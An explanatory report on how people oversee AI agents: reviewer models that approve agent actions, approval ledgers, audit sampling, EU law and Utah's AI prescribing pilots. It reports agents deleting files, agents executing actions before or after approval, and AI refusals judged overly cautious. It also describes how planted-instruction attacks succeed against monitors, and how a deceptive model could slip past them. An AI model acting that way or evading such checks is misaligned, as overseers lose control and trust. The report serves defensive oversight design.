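OpenAI's Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent can edit the project and run commands but normally can't reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional second agent that approves or rejects the first agent's requests to act outside the sandbox but doesn't review actions inside it. In May 2026, the user was still the default reviewer.

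*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

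Auto-review's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier, including the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up facts, such as who owns a job. But the extra material may contain planted instructions or persuasive claims, which Anthropic's design keeps out.

Auto-review stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

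In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions. The second figure covers only three types of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to need blocking.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that OpenAI's staff had approved. This figure measures agreement with people who may not have read what they approved, so the reviewer could have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9% and wrong to approve some of the 99.1%.

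Auto-review weighs risk against permission. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that auto-review can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Yang and colleagues found that low risk can also outweigh missing permission. Even when the limits were stated, the reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In 15 of those cases, its reasons mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

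Some of the worst accidents happen when no reviewer is active. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's explanation of a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or Auto-review. It didn't say how many people use each setting, so the statement doesn't show how much safer Auto-review is.

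Only one test has directly compared how well the two products resist attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The result mostly reflects the models rather than the reviewers. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Auto-review made the larger measurable difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test also excluded both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

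Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the zero figure. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later attacked auto mode and succeeded in most of a small number of attempts.

### Efficient oversight or a replacement for it?

Both companies describe the second model as a stand-in for a person. Anthropic calls it "a substitute for a human approver", and OpenAI's title includes the phrase "without synchronous human oversight".

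This is arguably efficient oversight because people still write the rules, set the limits of each task and review the finished work. They only stop approving routine actions one by one, which they did badly. Backslash Security, a security company, judged Anthropic's classifier "almost certainly better than the human it replaces", but called that a low bar. It also asked whether one AI model should guard another. Models can share blind spots, and Anthropic normally supplies both models in Claude Code.

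The way these systems escalate is a stronger reason for doubt. They turn to a person after repeated refusals. The limit of three in a row protects against an agent that keeps trying refused actions, but it doesn't catch the classifier's wrong approvals, because those produce no refusal. OpenAI adds that Auto-review isn't a safeguard against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox.

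Both systems replace human oversight of individual actions. People still control the rules and the results, but that only helps if someone reviews them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people ended up commenting on a much smaller share of the changes.

Auto mode is clearly safer than turning the checks off, and probably safer than approving prompts by habit. But Anthropic acknowledges that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

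Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but no default setting enforces this. A team can add ask-rules for commands that change production systems, so that a person gets a prompt even in auto mode. But those rules match a command as written, so they may miss one that the agent writes differently. Keeping production credentials out of the agent's account is safer because it doesn't depend on how the command is written.

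## Recording who approved what

In a single session with a coding agent, the developer may approve some actions, a standing rule others, and a classifier the rest. If one of those actions deletes a branch the whole team uses, the approval record should make it easy to find out which of the three approved it.

The record also makes one person or program responsible for each decision. After something goes wrong, investigators can use it to check whether a reviewer overlooked a warning or was never shown it. Auditors and courts may want evidence that a review happened. Once someone has checked that the decisions were right, they can also be used as labels for training a router.

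### What the record contains

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry stating that Alice approved a change doesn't identify which version she approved, which rules were in force or which steps led to the request. The paper proposes storing each approval in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Just before the agent's action takes effect, a separate program compares the action with the ledger entry and blocks it if the two don't match.

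This is how the record might look for the sofa refund, where the agent proposed £4,000 and the reviewer changed it to £2,000.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who decided | Helen Marsh, signed in to her own account |
| Type of decision | Person (other values: fixed rule, classifier, reuse of an earlier approval, timed out) |
| Authority | Refund reviewer, up to £5,000 per refund, valid until 31 December 2026 |
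| Who asked | Refund agent 3, working for the customer-service manager |
| Action proposed | Refund £4,000 to the Visa card ending 4471 for order 48213; hash 9c41… |
| Edit | Amount changed to £2,000: "customer asked for one sofa" |
| Action approved | Refund £2,000 to the same card for the same order; hash 5e07… |
| What was displayed | Saved copy of the screen, including the customer's message and the photo |
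| Rules in force | Refund policy, version 8: refunds over £500 need approval |
| Times | Sent 10:00, opened 10:35, answered 10:38 |
| Scope and expiry | This payment, once, before 6 p.m. the same day |
| Result | £2,000 paid at 10:40, with the bank's payment reference |

A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a piece of content. Changing even one character of the content produces a different code, so two matching hashes show that the content is the same.

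Teams are most likely to leave out the saved screen, which is also the field they are most likely to need in a dispute. Without it, Marsh couldn't show that a warning was missing when she decided. AWS also recommends recording the reviewer's reasons. Requiring a reason for every approval would probably fill the log with "ok", so it makes more sense to require one only for edits, refusals and the most serious approvals.

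A record this detailed contains personal data, and not everyone needs all of it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing different parts of it to different readers. An auditor needs the policy versions and permissions, while a customer should see only the action that concerned them, the reason for it, who is responsible and how to challenge it.

### When the record names the wrong decision-maker

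Many agents work through their user's account, so when an agent deletes a file, the log shows that the user did it. Each agent should have its own identity, and the log should list both the agent and the person it works for. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends a proposal about research records to agents. The extended proposal would tie every important action to the agent that took it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Nobody, including the company running the agent, could then change those details unnoticed.

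Giving the agent a separate identity doesn't stop it from acting without approval. Before agents, the person who approved a code change usually held the credential needed to put it into effect. Now the agent may hold that credential, so it can merge the change while the reviewer is still reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential only to the program that checks the ledger. Coding agents often lack this protection because they run commands in a terminal that gives them access to the user's credentials.

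A shared login such as "refunds-team" hides which person decided. Colleagues can share a queue of requests, but each should sign in with their own account. For large payments, the software can require proof of identity again at approval, since anyone can use an unlocked computer.

An agent can also change an action after approval. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the threats that evidence of human approval must address. The payment program can catch this by recomputing the hash immediately before paying. If the card number has changed, the hashes differ, the approval lapses and the request goes back to a reviewer. When the reviewer makes the change, as Marsh did, the record needs hashes of the original, the edit and the result.

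The hash protects only the content that went into it. The hash of the command `make clean` stays the same when someone edits the makefile, which determines what the command deletes. For commands like this, the hash also has to cover the files they depend on.

People or software can also stretch an approval to cover later actions. By default, one approval should permit one action, once. A mandate instead approves a batch of actions within set limits, such as refunds for Tuesday's outage up to £5,000 in total. Each refund should still get its own entry that points to the mandate, so the software can keep a running total. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that this kind of batch approval gives an auditor something to check, provided its limits are clear.

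Reusing an old approval because a new case looks the same is riskier. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow it only if the rules haven't changed, the relevant context matches exactly after minor formatting differences are removed, and the original reviewer still has the authority to approve it. The new entry must also point to the original decision, not another reuse, so an approval can't drift from case to case.

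In tests on public records of past decisions, reusing earlier decisions would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews of agents' pull requests, where a match required the same change and the same test results. For writing suggestions, it would have avoided 72% of reviews, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had actually decided. A match there required the same preceding text and prompt but not the same suggestion, so a decision could be applied to a suggestion nobody had reviewed.

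Authority can also grow as agents pass work to each other. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to £500 and asks a payments agent, which may pay up to £10,000, to send a customer £3,000. If the payments agent checks only its own limit, it will send the money without approval. Each request should carry the identifier of the original permission, and each agent should be able to narrow that permission but never widen it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes logging approvals and delegation requests as one ordered chain, because harm usually comes from a sequence of steps.

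This is harder when the other agent belongs to a different company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure. Until those standards exist, a company should treat an outside agent's claim that someone approved a request as unconfirmed, and apply its own review gate.

Finally, a log may attribute a classifier's approval to the person whose session it ran in. The software at the review gate should automatically record the type of decision and the version of the classifier or rule, and the agent should be unable to edit either. Common tools don't provide this record by themselves. According to *Right to History* (2026), the pause function in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, leaves no verifiable history, and the approval setting in OpenAI's development kit is just an on/off switch.

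Recording the type of decision also helps a team find a bad rule. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' translation data, one rule let short, apparently low-risk passages skip review. It accounted for about 8% of cases, and human editors had changed the text in roughly 63% of them. The researchers could trace the disagreements to that rule because each entry recorded what had made the decision. An edit doesn't prove that the original was wrong, but with so many edits, the rule clearly covered too much.

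### Finding what the log leaves out

Signing log entries and linking them by hashes makes later changes detectable, but it can't reveal an action that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Checking a hash-linked log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

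The record should therefore come from the review gate and the systems the agent acts on. The shop can also compare its approvals every day with the bank's list of payments. If a refund on the bank's list has no matching approval, either it bypassed the gate or the gate failed to record it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design remains largely untested in practice. They reconstructed records from 271,035 past decisions but didn't run the system in a working company. None of the three datasets contained proof that the reviewer had authority to decide, so the researchers had to invent that field for the test. Even a perfect record shows only that an authorised person or program made the decision under the rules, not that the decision was good.

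### Separation of duties

Under *separation of duties*, the person who starts an action cannot approve it. The rule is much older than AI. It exists because an employee who can both request and approve a payment can steal without an accomplice.

Agents make it easy to break the rule by accident. If an employee tells an agent to pay a refund and then approves the agent's request, the log lists two identities, but only one person has considered the payment. Software that only compares the requesting and approving accounts will accept this. It has to compare the approver with the person the agent works for, which is another reason to record both names. A second agent run by the same employee doesn't count as an independent approver either.

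Coding agents that ask their own user for permission don't separate duties. That is fine for changes to the user's own files, where the main risk is that the agent misunderstood, but it is not enough for payments, access rights or production systems, where the user may be careless or dishonest.

Adding a second approver after an independent first one is worthwhile if it saves more money than it costs. In the earlier refund example, 1% of refunds are wrong, each review costs £2 and the first reviewer catches 40% of the wrong refunds. The second reviewer can catch only errors among the remaining 60%. If they catch 40% of those, their review pays for itself on refunds above about £830 (2 / (0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4)). If they trust their colleague and catch only 10%, the threshold rises to about £3,300.

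A second approval also adds more delay than people expect. Suppose two reviewers split 24 requests an hour and each request takes two minutes on average to review. Under the queueing formula used earlier, a request waits about 1.3 minutes. If both reviewers have to approve every request, one after the other, each handles all 24 an hour, and a request waits 8 minutes for each reviewer, or 16 in total.

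A second approver is worth having for large or irreversible actions if the two approvers check different things, especially where one person could profit from approving alone. For routine requests, a second approval mostly adds delay. Both approvals must carry the same hash, or the two people may have approved different versions.

### What EU law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, in credit scoring and as a safety component of products such as medical devices. A coding agent or the shop's refund agent would normally fall outside this category. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work.

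In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

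Deployers have duties of their own. Under the Commission's edition of *Article 26*, they must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
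- tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace.

The Act requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must then each confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, except in some police and border uses. The 2024 text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* also requires these systems' logs to identify the people who did the checking. It doesn't set that minimum for other high-risk systems, so their logs can meet Article 12 and still fall well short of the record above.

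None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, and older guides still give that date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Duty | Applies to | From |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight, logging and deployers' duties | High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
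| The same duties | High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Already in force |
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | Decisions with serious effects on people | Already in force |

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duty on staff knowledge is fairly weak, since the 2026 regulation doesn't require organisations to guarantee any particular level of it. Detailed technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by that update.

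The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, matters sooner. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice read this as a ban with limited exceptions, such as explicit consent. It also held that producing a score can be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the software's recommendation. Legal commentary published by Mondaq concludes that human involvement must include real deliberation.

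The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. The company argued that people had been involved in the decisions. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court found their reviews to be only a symbolic act. The court therefore found that the decisions were based solely on automated processing, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

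An organisation whose agent proposes closing accounts or rejecting job applicants should expect the same questions about its review gate. In a lawsuit, its approval records would support its defence if they show that reviewers opened evidence, asked questions and overturned proposals, but they would support the person suing if they show that a reviewer approved 300 closures in an hour and changed none.

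People affected by a decision can also ask how it was made. According to a Mondaq review of 2025 judgments, the Court of Justice held that year, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied, including how it used the person's data. An organisation will find this hard to do a year later if nobody recorded which version of the rules or the model was in use.

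### Who takes the blame

Strictly linking each decision to a name can let a company blame a reviewer for faults in the process. Suppose Marsh has 200 requests a day, a target of 30 seconds each and a screen that leaves out the customer's message. She approves the £4,000 refund and is recorded as responsible for it. The record doesn't include the people who chose the target, designed the screen and bought the agent, so the company can discipline her without changing the process.

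Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already the usual arrangement. They say users bear almost all the responsibility for overseeing agents but have almost none of the tools needed to do it well. Official frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but rarely address whether anybody could do it at each decision.

Removing the reviewer's name would make things worse, because nobody would answer for the refund and investigators would have less to work with. Instead, the named reviewer should have authority, time and information. Article 26 partly supports this by requiring authority and support as well as competence. It doesn't mention time, though a reviewer with 30 seconds per case is hardly supported. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. IAPP looks for a named reviewer, their power to decide, the conditions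 for stepping in and a route for escalation.

The record can protect reviewers if it also covers their working conditions. It should include how many requests the reviewer had already judged that day, any time target they had, and who set the policy and approved the review screen. Reviewers also need an "I can't judge this" button that sends the request to someone else without counting as an approval or counting against their targets.

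After an accident, investigators should first establish whether the named person had enough time and information to refuse, and could have done so without being penalised. If Marsh saw the customer's message and had ten minutes to decide, the mistake is largely hers. If she had 30 seconds and was not shown the message, the manager who set up the process should be held responsible for the refund.

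## Checking the decisions that no longer reach a person

Once a router approves cases on its own, nobody checks whether each decision was right, so the company learns of a mistake only if someone notices the damage.

How soon anyone notices a mistake depends on the kind of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts software, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. A month without complaints is therefore better evidence that an agent's code is correct than that its contracts are.

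Refusing a request hides what would have happened if it had been approved, too. A shop learns that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go ahead, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends the money. Leitão and colleagues call this the problem of *selective labels*. A team also can't safely predict the missing human decisions from the reviewed cases, because those cases were unusually hard.

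### How a router learns to approve everything

Suppose a shop trains a router on 10,000 past refund requests. In 1,000 of them, the money would go to a different card from the one the customer paid with, and 100 of those are fraudulent. There is no other fraud, and reviewers never refuse a legitimate refund. The router escalates any type of request that reviewers refused more than 2% of the time.

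| | Reviewers caught all the fraud | Reviewers caught 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent refunds they refused | 100 | 5 |
| Apparent fraud rate for refunds to a different card | 10% | 0.5% |
| What the router does with these refunds | Escalates them | Approves them |
| Fraudulent refunds it approves | 0 | 100 |

Anthropic's paid testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after answering 50 or more prompts, so the right-hand column is plausible. A router trained on those labels would approve all 10,000 requests. If the team then tested it against the same labels, it would score 99.95%, disagreeing with the reviewers only on their five refusals.

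Retraining makes this worse because reviewers no longer see refunds to different cards, so they can't refuse any. If the team counts unchallenged approvals as correct, the apparent fraud rate drops from 0.5% to zero. A team should instead label an automatic approval "unknown" until it has better evidence, such as a careful audit or a fraud report from the bank.

Even reviewers who read the cases disagree with each other. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions in Utah, had physicians check the AI's decisions during the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician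 agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases where the first had not.

But the second physician looked only at renewals that the first had not approved, so the extra check could only raise the score. To measure how reliable the labels are, a company also has to send some approved cases to a second reviewer.

### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample gives the team labels that don't depend on the router's choices or on hurried reviewers. The procedure has six steps:

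1. List every case that went ahead without a person judging it, including those that a standing rule or a reused approval let through.
2. Before looking at any case, write down what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. The framework by Chatrath and colleagues lets an organisation require a sound process as well as a correct result, so a lucky guess can count as a failure.
3. Have software choose the cases at random after approval, so that nobody can predict which ones an auditor will see.
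4. Give the auditor the full record and plenty of time, and hide the router's verdict until they have recorded their own.
5. Send a second auditor every case where the first disagreed with the router, and some where they agreed.
6. Undo any harm that is still reversible, search for similar cases, and add the audited labels to the router's training data.

The auditor should read the agent's whole run, because the last action may look reasonable even though it rests on an earlier mistake. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, long before its symptom appeared. The auditor should also read the raw log. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. An auditor who read only these answers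 would have blamed an agent for them.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of all automatic approvals are errors. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance is exactly 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

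because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Random cases with no error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in 100,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These limits hold only if auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit for 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Finding one error in 300 cases also raises the limit, to 1.6%. To support "under 1%" with one error, the team needs about 475 cases.

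Teams can also mislead themselves by repeating an audit until it finds no errors. A router with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case audit without an error. If the team runs a new audit every month and relaxes review after the first clean one, there is a 45% chance that it will relax review for that router within a year. The team should pool the results of all its audits since the last change to the system.

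Small random samples usually miss rare harm. If 10 of 100,000 approvals are harmful, an audit of a random 1%, or 1,000 cases, will find none of them about nine times in ten. Finding none would support only the conclusion that the harm rate is under 0.3%, which allows for up to 300 harmful approvals, 30 times the real number. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the team would have to audit about 26,000 cases. One person auditing 80 cases a day would need 325 working days.

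### Looking where harm is more likely

The team can find more harm with the same effort by auditing more cases from risky groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 approvals involve a new recipient or an amount just under the limit, and 8 of the 10 harmful approvals are among them. The team audits 500 of these 2,000 and 500 of the rest.

| Group | Approvals | Harmful | Audited | Harmful cases found, on average | Approvals each audited case stands for |
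|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 2,000 | 8 | 500 | 2 | 4 |
| Lower risk | 98,000 | 2 | 500 | 0.01 | 196 |

The audit now finds about two harmful cases on average, instead of 0.1. But dividing two by the 1,000 audited cases would give a harm rate of 0.2%, or 200 in 100,000, which is 20 times too high. To correct for the unequal odds of selection, the team has to count each audited case as the number of approvals it stands for, a method called *inverse probability weighting*. Two harmful cases from the higher-risk group then count as eight, which gives an estimate of 8 in 100,000.

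The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single case can change it a lot. About one time in 100, the sample will include one of the two harmful cases from the lower-risk group, which adds 196 to the estimate. Even when all 500 cases sampled from that group are clean, they can't rule out nearly 600 harmful ones among its 98,000 approvals. This sampling is therefore much better at finding harm in the risky group than at proving that the other group is safe.

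Every case still needs some chance of being selected for audit, and the software should log that chance. If the team audits only the cases the router scored as risky, it will never see those the router wrongly scored as safe. Some of the groups should be defined by facts the router doesn't use.

### Planted cases and incident reports

A *planted test case* is a made-up request whose correct answer the team already knows. The team can create as many as it needs instead of waiting for rare harm to occur. A realistic case copies a real request but changes one important detail, such as the card number. The team should send planted cases to the router, to measure how many it escalates or blocks, and directly to reviewers, to measure how many they refuse.

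The software must never carry out a planted action, whoever approves it. Reviewers should know that the team plants cases, but not which ones. The team has to keep writing new cases, because if reviewers learn to recognise old ones, the catch rate will rise without any improvement in their judgement.

A small number of planted cases also gives an imprecise estimate. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their true catch rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. More importantly, a team can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of, but outsiders can help find others. Around three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but that an outside team had found potential vulnerabilities by attacking the system.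 Normal use was unlikely to reveal these vulnerabilities because most patients don't try to trick the software.

Incident reports can reveal harm that nobody thought to test for, but people report only what they notice and mind. A customer will complain about getting £200 too little but may not report getting £2,000 too much. Reporting therefore has to be easy for everyone who sees the results, including the staff who reconcile the payments. After each incident, the team should look for similar cases among past approvals and work out why the audits hadn't found any.

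### Loosening review in stages: Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's prescribing pilots show how an organisation can move from checking every decision to checking a sample. The state lets companies test AI that its existing rules would block, initially for up to 12 months. In October 2026 it approved an AI from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments for adults, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

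ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah's own description |
|---|---|---|
| Review before | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
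| Review afterwards | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews daily | Physicians review weekly |
| Sampling | A physician reviews a sample every week | Monthly audits of at least 10% of cases, plus every reported harm or clinical disagreement |

The difference between daily and weekly review matters, because a patient could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone corrected the prescription.

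If the first 100 patients produced no harmful prescription, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm would be 3%. After 500 patients without one, it would be 0.6%, or six patients in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for skin irritation but not for serious injury. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would be missed in a sample of 500 about 61% of the time.

"Clean" has to mean free of harm here, because physicians will disagree with some prescriptions anyway. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If the agreement rate were exactly 96%, the chance of 100 cases with no disagreement would be under 2%. Utah therefore requires at least 95% agreement before a company can apply to leave the first stage.

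An average like that can hide a few severe failures. Five disagreements in 100 could involve only the strength of a cream or five pregnant patients whom the AI should have turned away. Utah therefore also requires that the AI miss no *hard stops*, the rules that block or escalate patients such as minors and pregnant women. Chatrath and colleagues likewise allow for a limit on severe failures alongside the target for average reliability.

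A pilot tests those rules less thoroughly than its total number of applicants suggests. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant, only about ten of 500 applicants will test the pregnancy rule. Even if the AI stops all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of pregnant applicants. Stopping all of 300 simulated pregnant applicants as well would lower that limit to 1% without putting anyone at risk.

Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medication, faces stricter targets. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they check beforehand, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. If Legion barely passed both stages, with four disagreements and then nine, the true disagreement rate would probably be below 3.7% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second.

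How a company counts agreement can decide whether it passes. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would miss a 95% target, but the 97% rate that includes second opinions would meet it. Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah originally required 250 renewals in total before review could loosen. It changed this to 250 in each group of medications, so that many easy renewals can't lead to lighter review for a harder group.

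In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately and complained that it had learned of the arrangement only after the system went live. The state has since set up a working group with the board. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months.

Several of Utah's rules would suit a private company. A pilot advances only when evidence shows that it has met its targets. The state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to get written approval from the state office and the licensing division before changing its safety protocol. The online shop could similarly require the finance director's signature before the customer-service manager loosens review of refunds.

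All of this depends on reviewers judging the cases in the first stage for themselves. If they agree with the AI out of habit, 95% agreement isn't evidence that the AI is accurate, so the team should mix test cases in with the real ones from the start.

### When to restore full review

The team should return to approving every affected case beforehand when:

- the agent or the router gets a new model, including an update that the supplier made without asking
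- the agent gets a new tool, permission or source of data
- the mix of cases shifts, for example if refunds to different cards double from 10% of requests to 20%
- someone reports a serious incident, or the router lets through a kind of planted case it used to catch.

Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to checking every case.

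Tightening should be quick, so any reviewer should be able to trigger it without waiting for proof. The team also has to plan for the extra work it creates. If the router had reduced the shop's escalations from 200 a day to 20, full review would send all 200 to a reviewer with a budget of 80, who would soon be approving them without checking. To avoid this, the shop can restore full review only for the affected type of refund, bring in other reviewers, or make the agents wait.

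A minor change may not need the full process again. For a new model, the team can run old and planted cases through it, then require a shorter period of full review if the results match. The team should set the length of that period beforehand, since people will want the faster process back.

### Measures to watch together

Six measures cover most of what can go wrong, but any one of them can look good in a failing process.

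| Measure | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|
| Delay: median and 90th-percentile handoff latency | It falls when reviewers stop reading |
| Escalation rate: share of requests that go to a person | It falls when the router improves, and also when it learns to approve everything |
| Catch rate: share of planted harmful cases that the router or reviewers stop | It is high if the cases are too easy or people recognise them |
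| Audited misses: estimated harmful approvals, corrected for sampling odds | The estimate is often zero when the sample is small or the auditors are careless |
| Overturned decisions: share of escalated proposals that reviewers refuse or change | A low share can mean a good agent or inattentive reviewers |
| Bypasses: actions without a valid approval, and sessions with checks switched off | The count is zero if the log covers only actions that went through the review gate |

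Suppose the shop's median delay falls from 40 minutes to 5. If reviewers still catch 80% of planted cases and audits find no more misses than before, the process has probably improved. If the catch rate has dropped to 30% and the share of decisions overturned has fallen from 6% to 1%, the reviewers have probably stopped reading. If the delay fell because half the staff switched the checks off, you can detect this only by counting bypasses.

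Overturned decisions can also mislead a team. Doctronic's physicians called 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious", and the company said it could tune the system to approve more. That may be right, but the AI could then also approve more renewals that it should refuse. The team should check the catch rate and audited misses before and after any such change.

The team should calculate the measures separately for each type of case, because a large volume of delivery emails can hide a problem with refunds. It should also show the number of cases behind each figure, since a catch rate of 100% means little if the team planted only four.

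### Keeping reviewers able to judge

As the router improves, reviewers see fewer cases and get less practice. Nolla hopes its app will free dermatologists for complex patients, such as those at risk of skin cancer. That is a sensible use of scarce specialists, but a doctor who rarely sees ordinary acne may find it harder to notice when the AI has mistaken another condition for acne. A new reviewer may never have handled ordinary cases.

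One way to follow Mitchell and colleagues' advice on unassisted work is to send reviewers a share of the cases that the router would have approved. In the shop, the router approves 180 of the 200 daily requests, so sending 5% of those would give reviewers nine more a day. The software picks them at random, and the reviewer decides from the order and the customer's message before seeing the agent's proposal.

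The same nine cases then also serve as an audit sample and give the router trustworthy labels. Over 225 working days they add up to about 2,000 cases. If none contains an error, that is enough to support a claim that the error rate is under 0.15%. But the cases give reviewers little practice at recognising harm. If one in 100 is harmful, reviewers will see one about every 11 working days, so they also need planted cases to practise on.

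Reserving cases for a person to decide takes staff time, makes some customers wait, and may lead to worse decisions if the software is more accurate than the person. The shop can accept these drawbacks for small refunds. For prescriptions, a clinic should compare the physician's decision with the AI's before the patient receives anything, and ask a second physician if the two decisions differ.

The evidence on lost skill doesn't show how many cases reviewers of AI agents need to stay in practice, so a team can start by reserving a small share of cases for them and tracking each reviewer's catch rate on planted cases over several months. If that rate falls while workload and case difficulty stay the same, lack of practice is a plausible cause, and the team can reserve more cases to see whether the rate recovers.
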